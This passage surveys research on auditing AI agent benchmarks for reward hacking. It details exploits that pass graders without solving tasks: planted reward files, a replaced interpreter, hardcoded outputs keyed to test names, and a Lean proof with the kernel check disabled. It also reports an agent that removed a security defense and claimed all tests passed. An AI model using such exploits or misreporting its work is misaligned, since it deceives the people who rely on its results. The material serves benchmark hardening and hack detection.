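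BenchGuard gives each finding a category, a severity, a confidence score and citations to the files. It labels a finding "Confirmed" when the model estimates at least a 0.8 probability that the defect is real, even if nobody has checked it. Tu and colleagues say that these scores aren't calibrated and that an expert still has to review the findings.

BenchGuard found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's creators later confirmed. Their confirmation is good evidence that the defects are real, but not that BenchGuard finds most defects, because the list came from its own audit. BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, is a fairer test of recall because experts had independently revised 17 of 50 tasks, fixing what Tu and colleagues count as 24 separate issues. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13 of these issues exactly, and five models together identified 20.

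The five audits produced 383 findings, including duplicates across models. Tu and colleagues spent less than an hour sorting the findings that didn't match an expert revision. They judged 24 of these to be strong possible inconsistencies, covering five distinct problems. In one task, the reference program silently dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models flagged this, but the expert review had not. The whole audit of 50 tasks cost $14.38 and took under 12 minutes.

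*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) presents ABA, an auditor that can open files, inspect containers, run code and look up information over many steps. It could therefore check whether a suspicious path is reachable, while BenchGuard would have to infer this from the text. ABA also doesn't require benchmarks to be in a particular format, which made it practical to audit 168 of them. According to Rajan, it flagged over a quarter of their tasks. A flag can mean that a test accepts wrong work, but it can also mean that the reference answer is wrong or the environment drifts, so this figure is not the share of tasks that are hackable.

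### Proving that the tests contradict the task

BenchGuard's findings ultimately rest on a model's reading of several files. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) try to replace part of that judgment with a proof. Their system looks for conflicted tasks, in which no program can satisfy both the description and the tests.

SpecGuard divides the work among three agents so that bad tests can't influence its reading of the task. The first agent sees the description and the code but not the tests. It writes the intended behavior as a program in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The second agent translates the tests into Lean, with instructions not to correct them. The third writes a connector that passes each test's inputs to the first agent's program. Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, then computes the results and verifies that at least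 one violates a test.

Suppose somebody corrupted the Flipt test so that it expected a default logging level of "INFO". Working only from the issue, the first agent would write a function that returns "ERROR" when the configuration file leaves the setting out. The second would record that the test requires "INFO" for the same input. No function can return both. In symbols, the certificate proves

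$$\neg \exists f.\ \mathrm{Spec}_D(f) \land \mathrm{Test}_T(f)$$

where Spec_D is the formal version of the description D, Test_T is the formal version of the test suite T, and f stands for any implementation.

Anyone can recheck this proof without trusting the models that produced it. But the proof covers only the two translations, so if the first agent misread the issue, a valid proof would still lead to a false conclusion about the task. Biyani and Dvijotham reviewed 60 certified cases by hand and judged 52 of the translations faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. Of the wrong verdicts they examined, 69% came from errors in the connector and none from Lean's proof checking.

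The researchers tested SpecGuard on 349 SWE-bench tasks whose tests they had deliberately altered to contradict the task description. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard detected the conflict in 57.0% of the tasks and certified it in 51.1%. It wrongly cleared 8.1% and returned "inconclusive" on the other 34.9%. An LLM judge that used the same model to read the tests and code, and took the majority of five votes, wrongly cleared 39.8%.

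The judge never answered "inconclusive", so it must have detected the 60.2% of conflicts that it did not miss, slightly more than SpecGuard detected. SpecGuard misses fewer conflicts because it can answer "inconclusive". It also raised more false alarms, on 6.0% of the unaltered tasks compared with the judge's 2.3%. In a benchmark of 1,000 tasks with 100 conflicts, these rates would give SpecGuard 57 correct flags and 54 false ones, and the judge 60 correct and 21 false. Some of the false alarms may be real conflicts, since they were counted as false on the assumption that the original tests are sound. Even so, a curator who wants the most accurate list of flags might choose the judge, while one who wants evidence that a benchmark's maintainers can verify might prefer SpecGuard. SpecGuard cost $0.26 per task, compared with $0.84 for the five-vote judge.

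SpecGuard did less well on conflicts that arose naturally. On 22 cases from recent GitHub projects, it reported nine conflicts, eight of them with certificates, and wrongly cleared one case. The other twelve were inconclusive.

SpecGuard can't detect a test suite that checks too little. If Flipt's tests checked only that the program starts, an honest solution would satisfy both the description and the tests, and there would be no contradiction to prove. Tasks whose descriptions and tests conflict matter for reward hacking because an honest solution always fails, so every submission that passes is an exploit. In one such task, the description asked the agent to preserve a defense against session hijacking. The agent removed the defense to satisfy a corrupted test and reported that all tests passed.

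| System | What it reads | What it outputs | What supports a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchJack, review stages | The benchmark's whole repository | A ledger of flaws by class, severity and task | A file and line, then sometimes a working exploit |
| BenchGuard | Instructions, reference solution, evaluation script and environment, plus agent runs if available | Findings with a category, severity and confidence score | Citations and the model's judgment |
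| ABA | Files and containers, with tools to run code | Flagged tasks | The auditor's investigation, including code it ran |
| SpecGuard | Description and code first, tests separately | Conflict, no conflict or inconclusive | A machine-checked proof or an executed disagreement |

### One exploit for a whole benchmark

BenchJack's ledger lists flaws, but an agent may not be able to use all of them to raise its score. In its last main stage, the auditor therefore writes a script that runs the benchmark and tries to get the highest possible score without solving any tasks.

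The script usually replaces the language model under test with a mock, a program that answers every request with prepared text. The benchmark's agent software handles these answers as if a model had written them and carries out the actions they contain. A successful run shows that a model would get the score if it produced the same answers, but not that any model would produce them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their exploits may be hard for models to create in practice.

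Without restrictions this would be a pointless exercise, since the auditor could simply edit the scoring function to return full marks. The instructions therefore set some rules:

- The script must start the evaluation through the official entry point.
- It must use the benchmark's default agent. If there isn't a working one, the agent may have no more tools than the example agents in the repository.
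- It must not change the repository, and especially the evaluator, before the evaluation starts.
- The agent may not cheat with memorized answers or downloaded files, and the exploit can't depend on a user's configuration mistake.

The auditor rereads its script in a second call, fixes anything that breaks the rules, and records only the tasks that the exploit passed. It also keeps revising the exploit to pass more tasks, so the exploit can end up with several layers. In FrontierSWE, for example, the exploit plants a reward file with a perfect score. It also replaces the Python interpreter in case the scoring program would overwrite that file, and disables another tool that could bypass the replacement.

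Wang and colleagues report near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. The exploits passed every task in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld and WebArena, as well as 5,000 of 5,030 in NetArena, 74 of 75 in MLE-bench and 79 of 88 in SkillsBench. "Near-perfect" slightly overstates the SkillsBench score of 89.8%, although the nine failures came from container setup errors, not from any defense. On AgentBench, the exploit passed 300 of 903 tasks because it worked in only one of the benchmark's sections.

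When a benchmark is expensive to run, BenchJack can test an exploit on a small sample of one or two tasks from each category, with at least five to ten in all. Wang and colleagues say that they used the full benchmark for every reported rate, which matters because ten tasks would be weak evidence for a rate near 100%. Their task counts are consistent with this, except that they give 241 tasks for Terminal-Bench when describing the exploit and 89 in their list of benchmarks.

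Two exploits also seem to break the rules. The MLE-bench exploit downloads the original Kaggle data, even though the instructions forbid downloading files to cheat. The leak is real, but the auditor evidently didn't enforce the rule strictly in its second call, which validates the exploit. In WebArena, the mock also supplies the LLM judge's responses, which a tested agent can't do, although the leaked answer files would probably have been enough for many of the tasks that use a judge. The same coding agent writes and validates the exploits, so it's not surprising that some violations got through.

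Wang and colleagues say the audit can be expensive for large benchmarks and costly coding agents, but they don't give dollar figures.

### One wrong patch for each task

A benchmark-wide exploit shows almost nothing about how thorough the tests are. SWE-bench's conftest.py exploit, for example, would work even if the tests were perfect. An attacker has to write a separate wrong patch for each task to measure the tests' thoroughness.

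Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write exploits for the first 50 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, except one whose reference patch failed in his setup. For each task, the model received the issue, the tests that should start passing once the issue is fixed, and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, labeled as the fix it must not write. It proposed up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue, and rated its confidence in each from 1 to 10. Rajan then ran the patches rated 7 or higher in the task's own container with the benchmark's standard grader.

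Of the 127 patches that ran, 25 passed, on 14 of the 49 tasks. The attacker had rated all 127 at least 7 out of 10, so its confidence was a poor guide to which exploits would work. A model that predicted success only from reading the tests would have considerably overstated the problem.

The patches that worked were often crude. In one task, Django returned the wrong content for memoryview objects, which give Python programs access to raw binary data. The attacker's patch returned the word "memoryview" for every such object, because that was the content in the test. Another patch, for the astronomy library Astropy, checked which functions were running and behaved correctly only if one of them was a particular test. In a third task, Django ignored database changes stored in a certain kind of folder, and the patch fixed this only for the folder used in the test.

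On three of the 14 tasks, the only passing patches were equivalent to the reference patch, which left 11 hackable tasks (22.4%). A task counts as hackable if some passing patch behaves differently from the reference patch on at least one input that Rajan tried. This definition is broad, since two valid fixes can differ on an unusual input. Counting only differences on cases that the issue describes gives 4 tasks (8.2%), and counting only patches that a human reader considered real hacks gives 8 (16.3%).

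The audit can establish that many of these tasks accept wrong patches, but not the rate for SWE-bench Verified as a whole. Even for a random sample, 11 out of 49 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 36%. This sample wasn't random, but consisted of the first tasks in the dataset, which come from just two of its twelve projects, Astropy and Django.

Rajan ran a smaller attack on R2E-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for reinforcement learning. He drew 20 tasks from six projects, and 16 gave a usable result: the reference patch passed and at least one of the attacker's patches could be applied. At least one attack patch passed on four of the 16. On two of those four, the declared strategy of every passing patch matched the real fix, and Rajan couldn't run the patches to check whether they were genuine solutions because he had kept only excerpts of the files. He therefore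 reports between 2 and 4 hackable tasks out of 16.

### A stronger attacker and a smaller hint

Rajan repeated the SWE-bench attack with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the same prompt. It found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks in three runs, an average of 57.8% of the tasks. The tests hadn't changed, so the increase from 22.4% is due entirely to the newer model.

The three runs didn't find exactly the same tasks, and together they made 35 of the 49 hackable. A task that survives one run hasn't been shown to be safe, even against the same model. The averages over runs were:

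| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Wrong on a case the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference patch (one run) | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference patch | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Sonnet 5.5 was worse at writing incorrect fixes when the prompt left out the excerpt of the correct one, and Rajan's counts suggest two reasons. First, it passed fewer tasks by any means, an average of 24 per run instead of 32, probably because the excerpt had helped by showing which part of the code to change. Second, when it did pass a task without the excerpt, it was more likely to have solved it. About 65% of the tasks it passed without the excerpt were hackable, compared with about 89% with it.

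The second effect arises because an attacker that hasn't been shown the reference patch can't easily avoid it. If the real fix is one line, that line may be the shortest patch that passes. Without the excerpt, 28 of 91 passing patches matched the reference patch, compared with 6 of 141 with it. The attacker gave some of the matching patches names such as "minimal true fix". The model may also have reproduced fixes from its training data, since SWE-bench Verified is public. An audit that counts every passing patch as an exploit will therefore be wrong most often when its attacker has the least information.

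Attacking the 50 sampled tasks with Sonnet 4 cost $1.43 in API calls, or about three cents per task. Three rounds with Sonnet 5.5 cost $10.18.

### Attacks on newer benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is old, and its weaknesses are well known. Rajan also attacked four benchmark releases from 2026 with Sonnet 5.5. The model attempted each task once with only the information a tested agent would have (a blind attack), and usually a second time after also reading the tests (a white-box attack). An attack that passed the benchmark's tests counted only if it failed an additional test that the reference solution passed.

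| Benchmark | Tasks attacked | Hackable |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 100, sampled from 642 | 23 (23%) |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 112 | 9 (8.0%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 | 2 (3.2%) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 67 | 1 (1.5%) |

SWE-bench Pro V2 had the highest rate, even though its maintainers had already repaired or retired most of the original tasks. In one exploit, code that should rewrite database queries was just a table of the 16 queries in the tests. In another, a security option that should reject untrusted arguments rejected only the two used in the tests. For another 35 of the 100 tasks, Rajan couldn't determine whether the accepted patch was correct. He didn't count these patches because some may be genuine fixes, so the 23% is best read as a minimum for this attacker.

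DeepSWE, another set of programming tasks, had a lower rate but some subtler exploits. One task asked for a codec, a pair of functions that turn data into a compact form and back. The attacker's version kept part of the data in the running program's memory, so decoding worked in the tests, which encoded and decoded in the same process. Decoding would fail for anyone who saved the encoded data and opened it later.

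The two exploits in Terminal-Bench 4.1 are entirely different from the wrong patches. In one task, the agent had to break a cipher, but it could read the set of sentences from which the hidden message came. In the other, it had to write a proof in Lean, and the grader accepted one that had switched off the kernel's check. A Lean certificate, including one from SpecGuard, is independent evidence only if the person checking it confirms that the kernel ran.

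Terminal tasks may not always be so resistant. Rajan cites a larger survey, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, in which Zhong, Segal and colleagues used attacking agents on 1,968 terminal tasks and found 323 (about 16%) hackable. Their method also repairs the tasks it breaks. They confirmed the exploits with an LLM judge and checked 49 environments by hand, whereas Rajan required each exploit to fail an executed test. The difference between their 16% and Rajan's 3.2% could come from the tasks, the attackers or the standard of proof.

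Rajan also cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 69.9% of its attacks on Terminal-Bench before the graders were hardened. His own result of 2 of 62 therefore seems to reflect a single quick attempt on a newer release more than a general property of terminal tasks.

### What the attacker is allowed to see

Rajan separates blind attacks from white-box ones only for the two Terminal-Bench releases. All three exploits came from an attacker that had read the grader, and the blind attacker found none in 129 tasks. The exploited task in Terminal-Bench-Science was to recover text from simulated DNA storage, and the grader generated that text from a fixed seed. An attacker that knew the seed from reading the grader could generate the same text and ignore the DNA data. Without the seed, solving the task might well be easier than guessing.

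He gives only combined totals for SWE-bench Pro V2 and DeepSWE. Still, a table of exactly the 16 tested queries would be hard to write without seeing the tests, so at least some of the Pro V2 exploits probably needed white-box access.

More time doesn't necessarily make up for not seeing the tests. Rajan's persistent agent on Terminal-Bench-Science had an hour per task and instructions to work out how the grader might behave, build its own imitation of it and try at least three kinds of attack. It wasn't allowed to read the tests or tamper with the grading, and it passed none of the 61 tasks it finished.

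A blind attack is closer to leaderboard conditions, where the agent usually gets a task description and one attempt. A model in training doesn't see the tests either, but it may attempt the same task many times, and each reward gives it some information about what the tests accept. It could gradually learn a shortcut that a blind attacker would never guess in one try. White-box access is therefore the more cautious choice for training data, even though it will also expose some exploits that no model would have found. Showing the attacker the reference patch is harder to justify as a simulation, since a model in training never sees it. Seeing the patch mainly helps the attacker avoid writing the correct fix by accident.

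A hackability rate therefore depends on both the tests and the attacker. On the same 49 tasks it was 22.4%, 32.0% or 57.8%, depending on the model and on whether the model saw 30 lines of the reference patch. If a curator audits a dataset with a strong attacker, repairs some tests and then audits it again with a weaker attacker, the rate could fall by more than half even if the repairs did nothing. To compare two datasets or two versions of one, an auditor has to keep the model, prompt, access and number of attempts the same. Rerunning the old version with the new attacker costs a few cents per task, so it is usually affordable.

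## Confirming that a passing exploit is wrong

A passing score is enough to confirm an exploit that makes no attempt at the task, such as SWE-bench's conftest.py exploit, which leaves the bug in place. But a patch that edits the faulty code might fix it properly, even if the attacker meant to write a fake. In an R2E-Gym task from the Python web library aiohttp, the attacker called one of its strategies "hardcode_writelines_fix", but the strategy joined the pieces of a message before sending them, which is the same fix the reference patch makes.

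A patch meant as an exploit can turn out to be a correct fix, and this happens often enough to distort a hackability rate. When Rajan left the reference excerpt out of the prompt, nearly a third of Sonnet 5.5's passing patches matched the real fix. An auditor therefore needs to check separately that each passing patch is wrong.

### Comparing a patch with the reference

Rajan checks each passing patch in two stages. First, a script compares the lines changed by the patch with those changed by the reference, after normalizing both to remove superficial differences. If they match, the attacker has written the fix. This check takes very little compute, but it misses correct fixes that are written differently.

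In the second stage, a language model writes a probe, a script that calls the patched code with a set of inputs and records the results. The probe runs twice on the reference and once on the candidate. Some results vary between runs for reasons unrelated to the patch, such as containing a timestamp or a memory address, so the check drops any input on which the two reference runs give different results. It then counts a difference for each remaining input on which the candidate's result doesn't match the reference's.

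The Django task about memoryview objects shows both stages at work. Django should send the raw bytes that such an object holds, and the reference patch gets them with Python's `bytes()` function. The attacker wrote three patches that passed:

| What the patch does with a memoryview | Text comparison | Probe | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the word "memoryview" | No match | Differs, on an input from the issue | Real hack |
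| Decodes the bytes as UTF-8 text, then encodes them again | No match | Differs | Real hack |
| Calls the object's `tobytes()` method | No match | Same | Equivalent to the reference |

The third patch calls `tobytes()` where the reference calls `bytes()`, so its text doesn't match the reference's and it goes on to the probe. The probe might try three memoryviews, containing "memoryview", "hello" and the single byte 0xFF. The two reference runs would agree on all three inputs, so the check would keep them all. The patch would return the same bytes as the reference each time, and the check would class it as equivalent. The first patch would give the wrong answer on "hello", and the second would crash on 0xFF, which never occurs in valid UTF-8 text. Because those two patches are wrong, the task would stay on the list of hackable tasks, even though the third "exploit" is a good fix.

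In the audit with Sonnet 4, 25 patches passed. The text comparison matched five of them to the reference. The probe found no difference in behavior for two more and found a difference for the other 18. On three Django tasks, the only passing patches were copies of the reference, so removing those tasks reduced the number flagged from 14 to 11. The remaining copy and the two patches for which the probe found no difference belonged to tasks that also had a passing patch that behaved differently, so those tasks stayed flagged.

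The free text comparison therefore made the whole correction to this audit's rate. The probe would have changed the rate only if a reworded fix, like the `tobytes()` patch, had been the only patch to pass on some task. A "same" result also doesn't prove that two patches are equivalent, since it covers only the inputs the model tried.

### When different behavior is not wrong

Two correct programs can behave differently, so a difference from the reference solution is only a reason to look more closely. The best evidence on how often such differences are errors comes from *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025), which examines 877 passing patches from three coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. The agents attempted the tasks normally, with no instruction to cheat.

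The PatchDiff tool writes tests that distinguish a patch from the reference patch. It first runs the project's existing tests and records which functions they call on the way to the patched code. It selects up to ten of these functions, gives a language model (GPT-4o mini) both patches and the surrounding code, and prompts it to write tests that pass under one patch and fail under the other. If an attempt fails to distinguish the patches and some of its tests fail under both, the model gets two rounds to repair it. PatchDiff then runs each promising test 20 times on each patch and keeps those that pass every time on one patch and fail at least once on the other.

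The last step is meant to remove flaky tests, which pass or fail at random, but it is weaker than it looks. Suppose a test fails at random in a fraction f of runs, whichever patch is in place. The chance that it passes all 20 runs on a given patch is

$$q = (1 - f)^{20}$$

and the filter keeps it with probability 2q(1 − q). For a test that fails 5% of the time, q is about 0.36 and the filter keeps the test 46% of the time. Rajan's rule of two reference runs and one candidate run would report a false difference with probability f(1 − f), or about 5%. Requiring a test to fail all 20 runs on the second patch would nearly eliminate the problem for PatchDiff, at the cost of missing bugs that appear only sometimes. Flakiness may not have mattered much in practice, since the manual review didn't attribute any of the differences to it.

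PatchDiff found a difference for 29.6% of the passing patches. The researchers reviewed 77 of these divergent patches by hand and found that 22 (28.6%) were certainly incorrect and 4 were certainly correct. They couldn't tell whether the other 51 were correct, so the true share of incorrect patches among the 77 could be anywhere from 29% to 95%.

One of the clear errors was in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Creating a point with evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates, even when the coordinates were ordinary numbers. The reference patch corrected the faulty check, while the agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. PatchDiff's test created a point that did have an imaginary coordinate, which the reference patch rejected and the agent's patch accepted.

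In a typical undecidable case, saving a figure from the plotting library Matplotlib in Python's pickle format caused a crash. The reference patch and the agent's patch both stopped the crash, but after a figure was reloaded, its canvas (the surface it draws on) was accessible with the reference patch and empty with the agent's. The issue didn't specify either behavior, and the agent's approach is a common way to handle such problems.

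In two of the four correct cases, the difference came from changes in the reference patch that had nothing to do with the issue. In the other two, PatchDiff's test used inputs for which the program has no defined behavior.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the reference's untested behavior into what the task states outright, what it implies to a reader who knows the project, and what it leaves to the programmer. A patch has to do what the task states but needn't copy the reference's incidental choices. Implied behavior is the hardest to judge because it depends on what a reader could reasonably infer. For example, one task requires a command-line tool to accept a format and a file name separated by a colon, but doesn't mention file names that themselves contain a colon. The reference handles those names, many agents' patches don't, and no test covers them.

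Yao and colleagues decide such cases by looking at what other models did. If a requirement appears nowhere in the prompt and more than half of the models with passing solutions skip it, they attribute the failure to the prompt and don't count it against the patch. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE have an underspecified prompt. The rule is sensible but, as they acknowledge, imperfect. Models may skip something they have identified as required because tests rarely reward it, or they may all misread the task the same way.

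### Counting only what the issue states

Rajan uses a simpler criterion, in which the model that writes the probe tags the inputs that come from the issue. A stricter count then includes only tasks where a passing patch behaves incorrectly on a tagged input. This lowers Sonnet 4's rate from 22.4% to 8.2% and Sonnet 5.5's rate with the excerpt by a similar proportion, so Sonnet 5.5, the stronger attacker, still finds two to three times as many hackable tasks as Sonnet 4.

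The stricter count removes some doubtful cases. In one, the issue describes a Django function that mishandles an empty list of field names. The reference fixes this for any empty collection, while the attacker's patch fixes it only for an empty list. It's debatable whether that patch is wrong, and the human reader called it borderline.

But the stricter count also removes some obvious hacks. Astropy's tool for copying documentation from a parent class to its subclasses ignored properties. Two of the attacker's patches made it work only for a property named "bar", the name in the test. The probe found the difference, but not on an input tagged as coming from the issue, so the stricter count leaves this task out. It also leaves out three more tasks with patches that the human reader considered real hacks, so it includes 4 tasks while the reader's count includes 8. The second memoryview patch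 also lacks the tag, even though the reader noted that binary data was exactly the case described in the issue. These tags come from a language model and are evidently not very reliable.

Wang, Pradel and Liu found 22 patches that were certainly incorrect. Of these, 11 did what the issue asked but broke something else, as in the SymPy example, and another three made unnecessary changes that did harm. A criterion limited to inputs from the issue would probably miss most of these 14, because people who report a bug rarely list everything that already works.

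The 8.2% figure is probably too low for Sonnet 4, and the 22.4% figure may include some valid alternative fixes. PatchDiff's 28.6% can't be used to estimate how many, because its patches were honest attempts, and a patch written to cheat is more likely than an honest one to be wrong when it differs from the reference. In the Sonnet 4 audit, the human reader classed 11 of the 18 differing patches (61%) as real hacks and the other seven as borderline.

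### What judges, readers, probes and tests get wrong

An auditor could also ask an LLM judge whether a patch is wrong, perhaps showing it the reference patch. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, tested this at Google with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 115 patches that had passed their tests. When the judge was shown the reference patch, its verdicts agreed with the consensus of three engineers at a Cohen's kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their figures imply that the judge accepted about 29 of the 71 patches that the engineers considered invalid.

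A judge can also make the opposite mistake of treating the reference patch's design as a requirement. Shi and colleagues had the model write a checklist for each bug from the reference patch, and engineers then edited the checklists. They found requirements too specific to the reference in 10 of 50 checklists, along with many other unnecessary demands. The judge accepted 66% of the valid patches with the unedited checklists and 93% with the edited ones, and kappa rose to 0.57.

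More recent results look much better for judges, but they're hard to interpret. In *SWE-Cycle* (2026), human reviewers examined 371 cases in which an LLM judge and a test script disagreed about a patch, and sided with the judge in 366. However, the reviewers could see the judge's score and reasoning and may have deferred to a persuasive explanation, so the result is weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy than a blind review would be.

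Human readers are an imperfect standard too. When three of the Google researchers independently wrote their own criteria and rated 52 patches, their agreement was only 0.31 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of the measure for more than two raters. Three new raters who shared one set of carefully written criteria reached 0.66. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four project maintainers reviewed proposed changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They accepted only about 68% of the 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. Maintainers reject patches for poor style as well as for bugs, so an auditor who asks a reader to confirm an exploit should ask specifically whether the code does what the task requires.

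Executing code avoids many of these disputes, but probes and tests have their own errors:

| Kind of confirmation | Why it may call a correct patch wrong | Why it may miss a wrong patch |
|---|---|---|
| The exploit's own passing score | The attacker may have written a real fix | The run may fail to return a result |
| LLM judge | It may treat the reference's choices as requirements | It may overlook a requirement or misread what the code does |
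| Human reader | Readers apply different criteria and may object to style | The reader may overlook a requirement |
| Probe | The reference may do something the task left open | No input may trigger the fault, or the reference may share it |
| Test of a requirement | The test may enforce one reading of a vague task | The test may not reach the fault, or the reference may fail it too |

The last two rows depend on the reference being correct and complete. If the reference doesn't do something the task requires, it fails a sound test of that requirement, and the auditor discards the test. Yao and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen in the tasks they audit. Similarly, a probe reports no difference when the candidate and the reference make the same mistake.

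A test that passes on the reference may also be unfair to other solutions. For example, it might require the exact wording of the reference's error message. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) therefore evaluates generated tests on several correct and incorrect patches for each issue. An auditor usually has only one correct patch, so someone still has to compare the test with the task description. If the description supports the test, a failure is stronger evidence than a difference in behavior alone, because it shows which requirement the patch violates and anyone can rerun the test.

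Probes may miss faults in a patch when the same model family wrote both, and Rajan used Claude models for both jobs. If Claude tends to overlook empty inputs, for example, the attacker may write a patch that fails on them, and the probe may never test them. The check would then clear a wrong patch, and the hackability rate would come out too low. Rajan lists the reliance on one family as a limitation but doesn't measure its effect. Having a second family write probes for the same patches would be an easy way to measure it. It would also help to have people read more of the patches, since nobody read any of the 179 differing patches from Sonnet 5.5.

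### Leaderboard scores as a test of the audit

Another way to check an audit is to see how ordinary agents do on the tasks it flags. If a flagged task's tests are weak, wrong patches should pass them and raise the task's pass rate. Rajan tried this with the public results of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified.

On average, the submissions passed 63.5% of the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked in its first run, compared with 25.7% of the other tasks. Some of this gap arises because the hacked tasks are easier. Among tasks with the same human difficulty rating in SWE-bench Verified, the gap narrows to 28.6 percentage points, and it is positive for 130 of the 134 submissions.

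The agreement among submissions is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all attempted the same 49 tasks. If the flagged tasks happen to be easy for some unrelated reason, nearly every submission will do better on them. Adding more submissions doesn't fix this, so the comparison has to account for chance variation in which tasks were flagged.

A script flags 28 tasks at random, with the same number at each difficulty level as in the real set, calculates the gap, and repeats this 2,000 times. If random flags often produce a gap as large as the real one, the real gap could easily be due to chance. At most 1 draw in 2,000 did, so the real flags clearly pick out tasks that agents find easier to pass. Matching on the size of the reference patch as well did not change this conclusion.

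However, they might do so even if the tests aren't weak. To hack a task, the attacker has to get a patch past the tests, and it did this on only 32 tasks, including those where the patch was a real fix. All 28 hackable tasks are among these 32. Flagging all 32 gives a gap of 27.1 points, almost as large as the original, so most of the gap seems to reflect whether a language model can pass the task at all.

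Rajan then drew random flags only from tasks that the attacker could pass. The real flags no longer stood out from these random ones (p = 0.09, so about 9% of random draws gave a gap at least as large). This comparison has little power because each random set contains 28 of the 32 tasks and therefore shares at least 24 with the real set.

Pooling the three attacker runs lets the random comparison sets differ more from the real set. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 tasks at least once and hacked 29 of them at least twice, so a random set of 29 from those 39 can differ from the real set by up to ten tasks. The gap for the real set is 30.9 points, and only 1.4% of random sets matched for difficulty have a gap at least that large (p = 0.014). Using all 35 tasks that the attacker hacked at least once gives a similar result (p = 0.018).

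This is some evidence that weak tests raise pass rates beyond what passability explains. Rajan tried several ways of choosing the flags, which makes any single p-value weaker evidence. However, weak tests are one reason a task is passable, so matching on passability may remove part of the effect he was looking for.

The results for Sonnet 4's flags show why a correlation like this can't validate an audit. Before the reference check, its 14 flagged tasks had a gap of 14.1 points, positive for 123 of the 134 submissions, but random flags produced a gap that large 8% of the time. Removing the three tasks where the attacker had only copied the fix made the list more accurate but cut the gap to 7.6 points, because other models can likely also solve a task where the attacker happens to find the real fix. Using the gap to measure the audit's quality would therefore suggest that checking the exploits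 had made it worse.

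## Finding reward hacking in solutions that have already passed

Once solutions have passed, an auditor can read the patches, and often the trajectories, rather than guess how a submission might go wrong, as they must before any model has attempted the task. The patches show which mistakes are worth testing for, and the trajectories can reveal things that the patches can't, such as an agent copying the fix from the project's history. But every new submission needs its own audit, while a curator can audit a task once.

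### Asking a judge whether the agent cheated

The quickest way to check a passing solution is to give its trajectory to an LLM judge. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) measures how well this works using TRACE, a set of 517 coding trajectories. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them as conversations between a user and a coding agent, averaging 26 messages each, and three software engineers checked them. Of these, 249 are honest, and the rest contain hacks from 54 categories. In one, the user asks for faster code and the agent raises the time limit instead.

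GPT-5.2, the best judge the researchers tested, scored 45% when it saw one trajectory at a time and 63% when it compared several. Random guessing would score about 50% on this mix of trajectories, so 45% is a poor result. The scores are macro F1, which is the average of one F1 score for hacked trajectories and one for honest ones, each combining precision and recall. At one point the researchers wrongly describe the 63% as the share of hacks that the judge caught.

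A judge can score low because it is cautious. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged an honest trajectory, but it missed most of the hacks. It also improved the most, by 34 points, when it saw ten trajectories together, presumably because the honest ones showed it what ordinary work looks like. Judges were better at naming the type of hack when honest trajectories made up 90% of the group than when they made up 25%. This could be a problem during training, because a model that has learned an exploit may use it in most of its attempts, leaving the judge few honest ones for comparison.

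Judges were fairly good at recognizing hacks with a visible form, such as an edited test. Their scores for naming these types ranged from about 0.6 to 0.95. For hacks that depend on meaning, such as using leaked information or misusing a tool, the scores fell to between 0 and 0.4. The engineers did well on both. Deshpande and colleagues read the judges' reasoning and found that judges often excused a hack because the user in the conversation had accepted the result or the agent had admitted taking a shortcut, although neither means that the agent did the task.

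### Results change with the source of the trajectories

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public datasets, including TRACE, into one benchmark of 92,761 rows. About 72% of the rows are multiple-choice questions, but they tested six models as judges on only 5,021 free-form responses from six of the datasets.

They report the results as AUC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen hack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest response. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best judge, Qwen 3.5 Flash, reached 0.962 and classified 93% of the responses correctly. These figures look far better than the TRACE results, but almost three quarters of the responses came from two datasets without long agent runs. Accuracy was quite different on TRACE and MALT, a METR dataset of agent trajectories:

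| Judge | Accuracy on the other four datasets | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.1% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 73.6% | 83.0% |

The sixth model, Grok 4.1 Fast, became unavailable on the commercial service before the MALT test was complete. The share of hacks caught by the top four judges in the table fell by 25 to 28 percentage points on MALT and TRACE. GPT-5 Nano's share rose, but it also flagged 35% of all honest responses.

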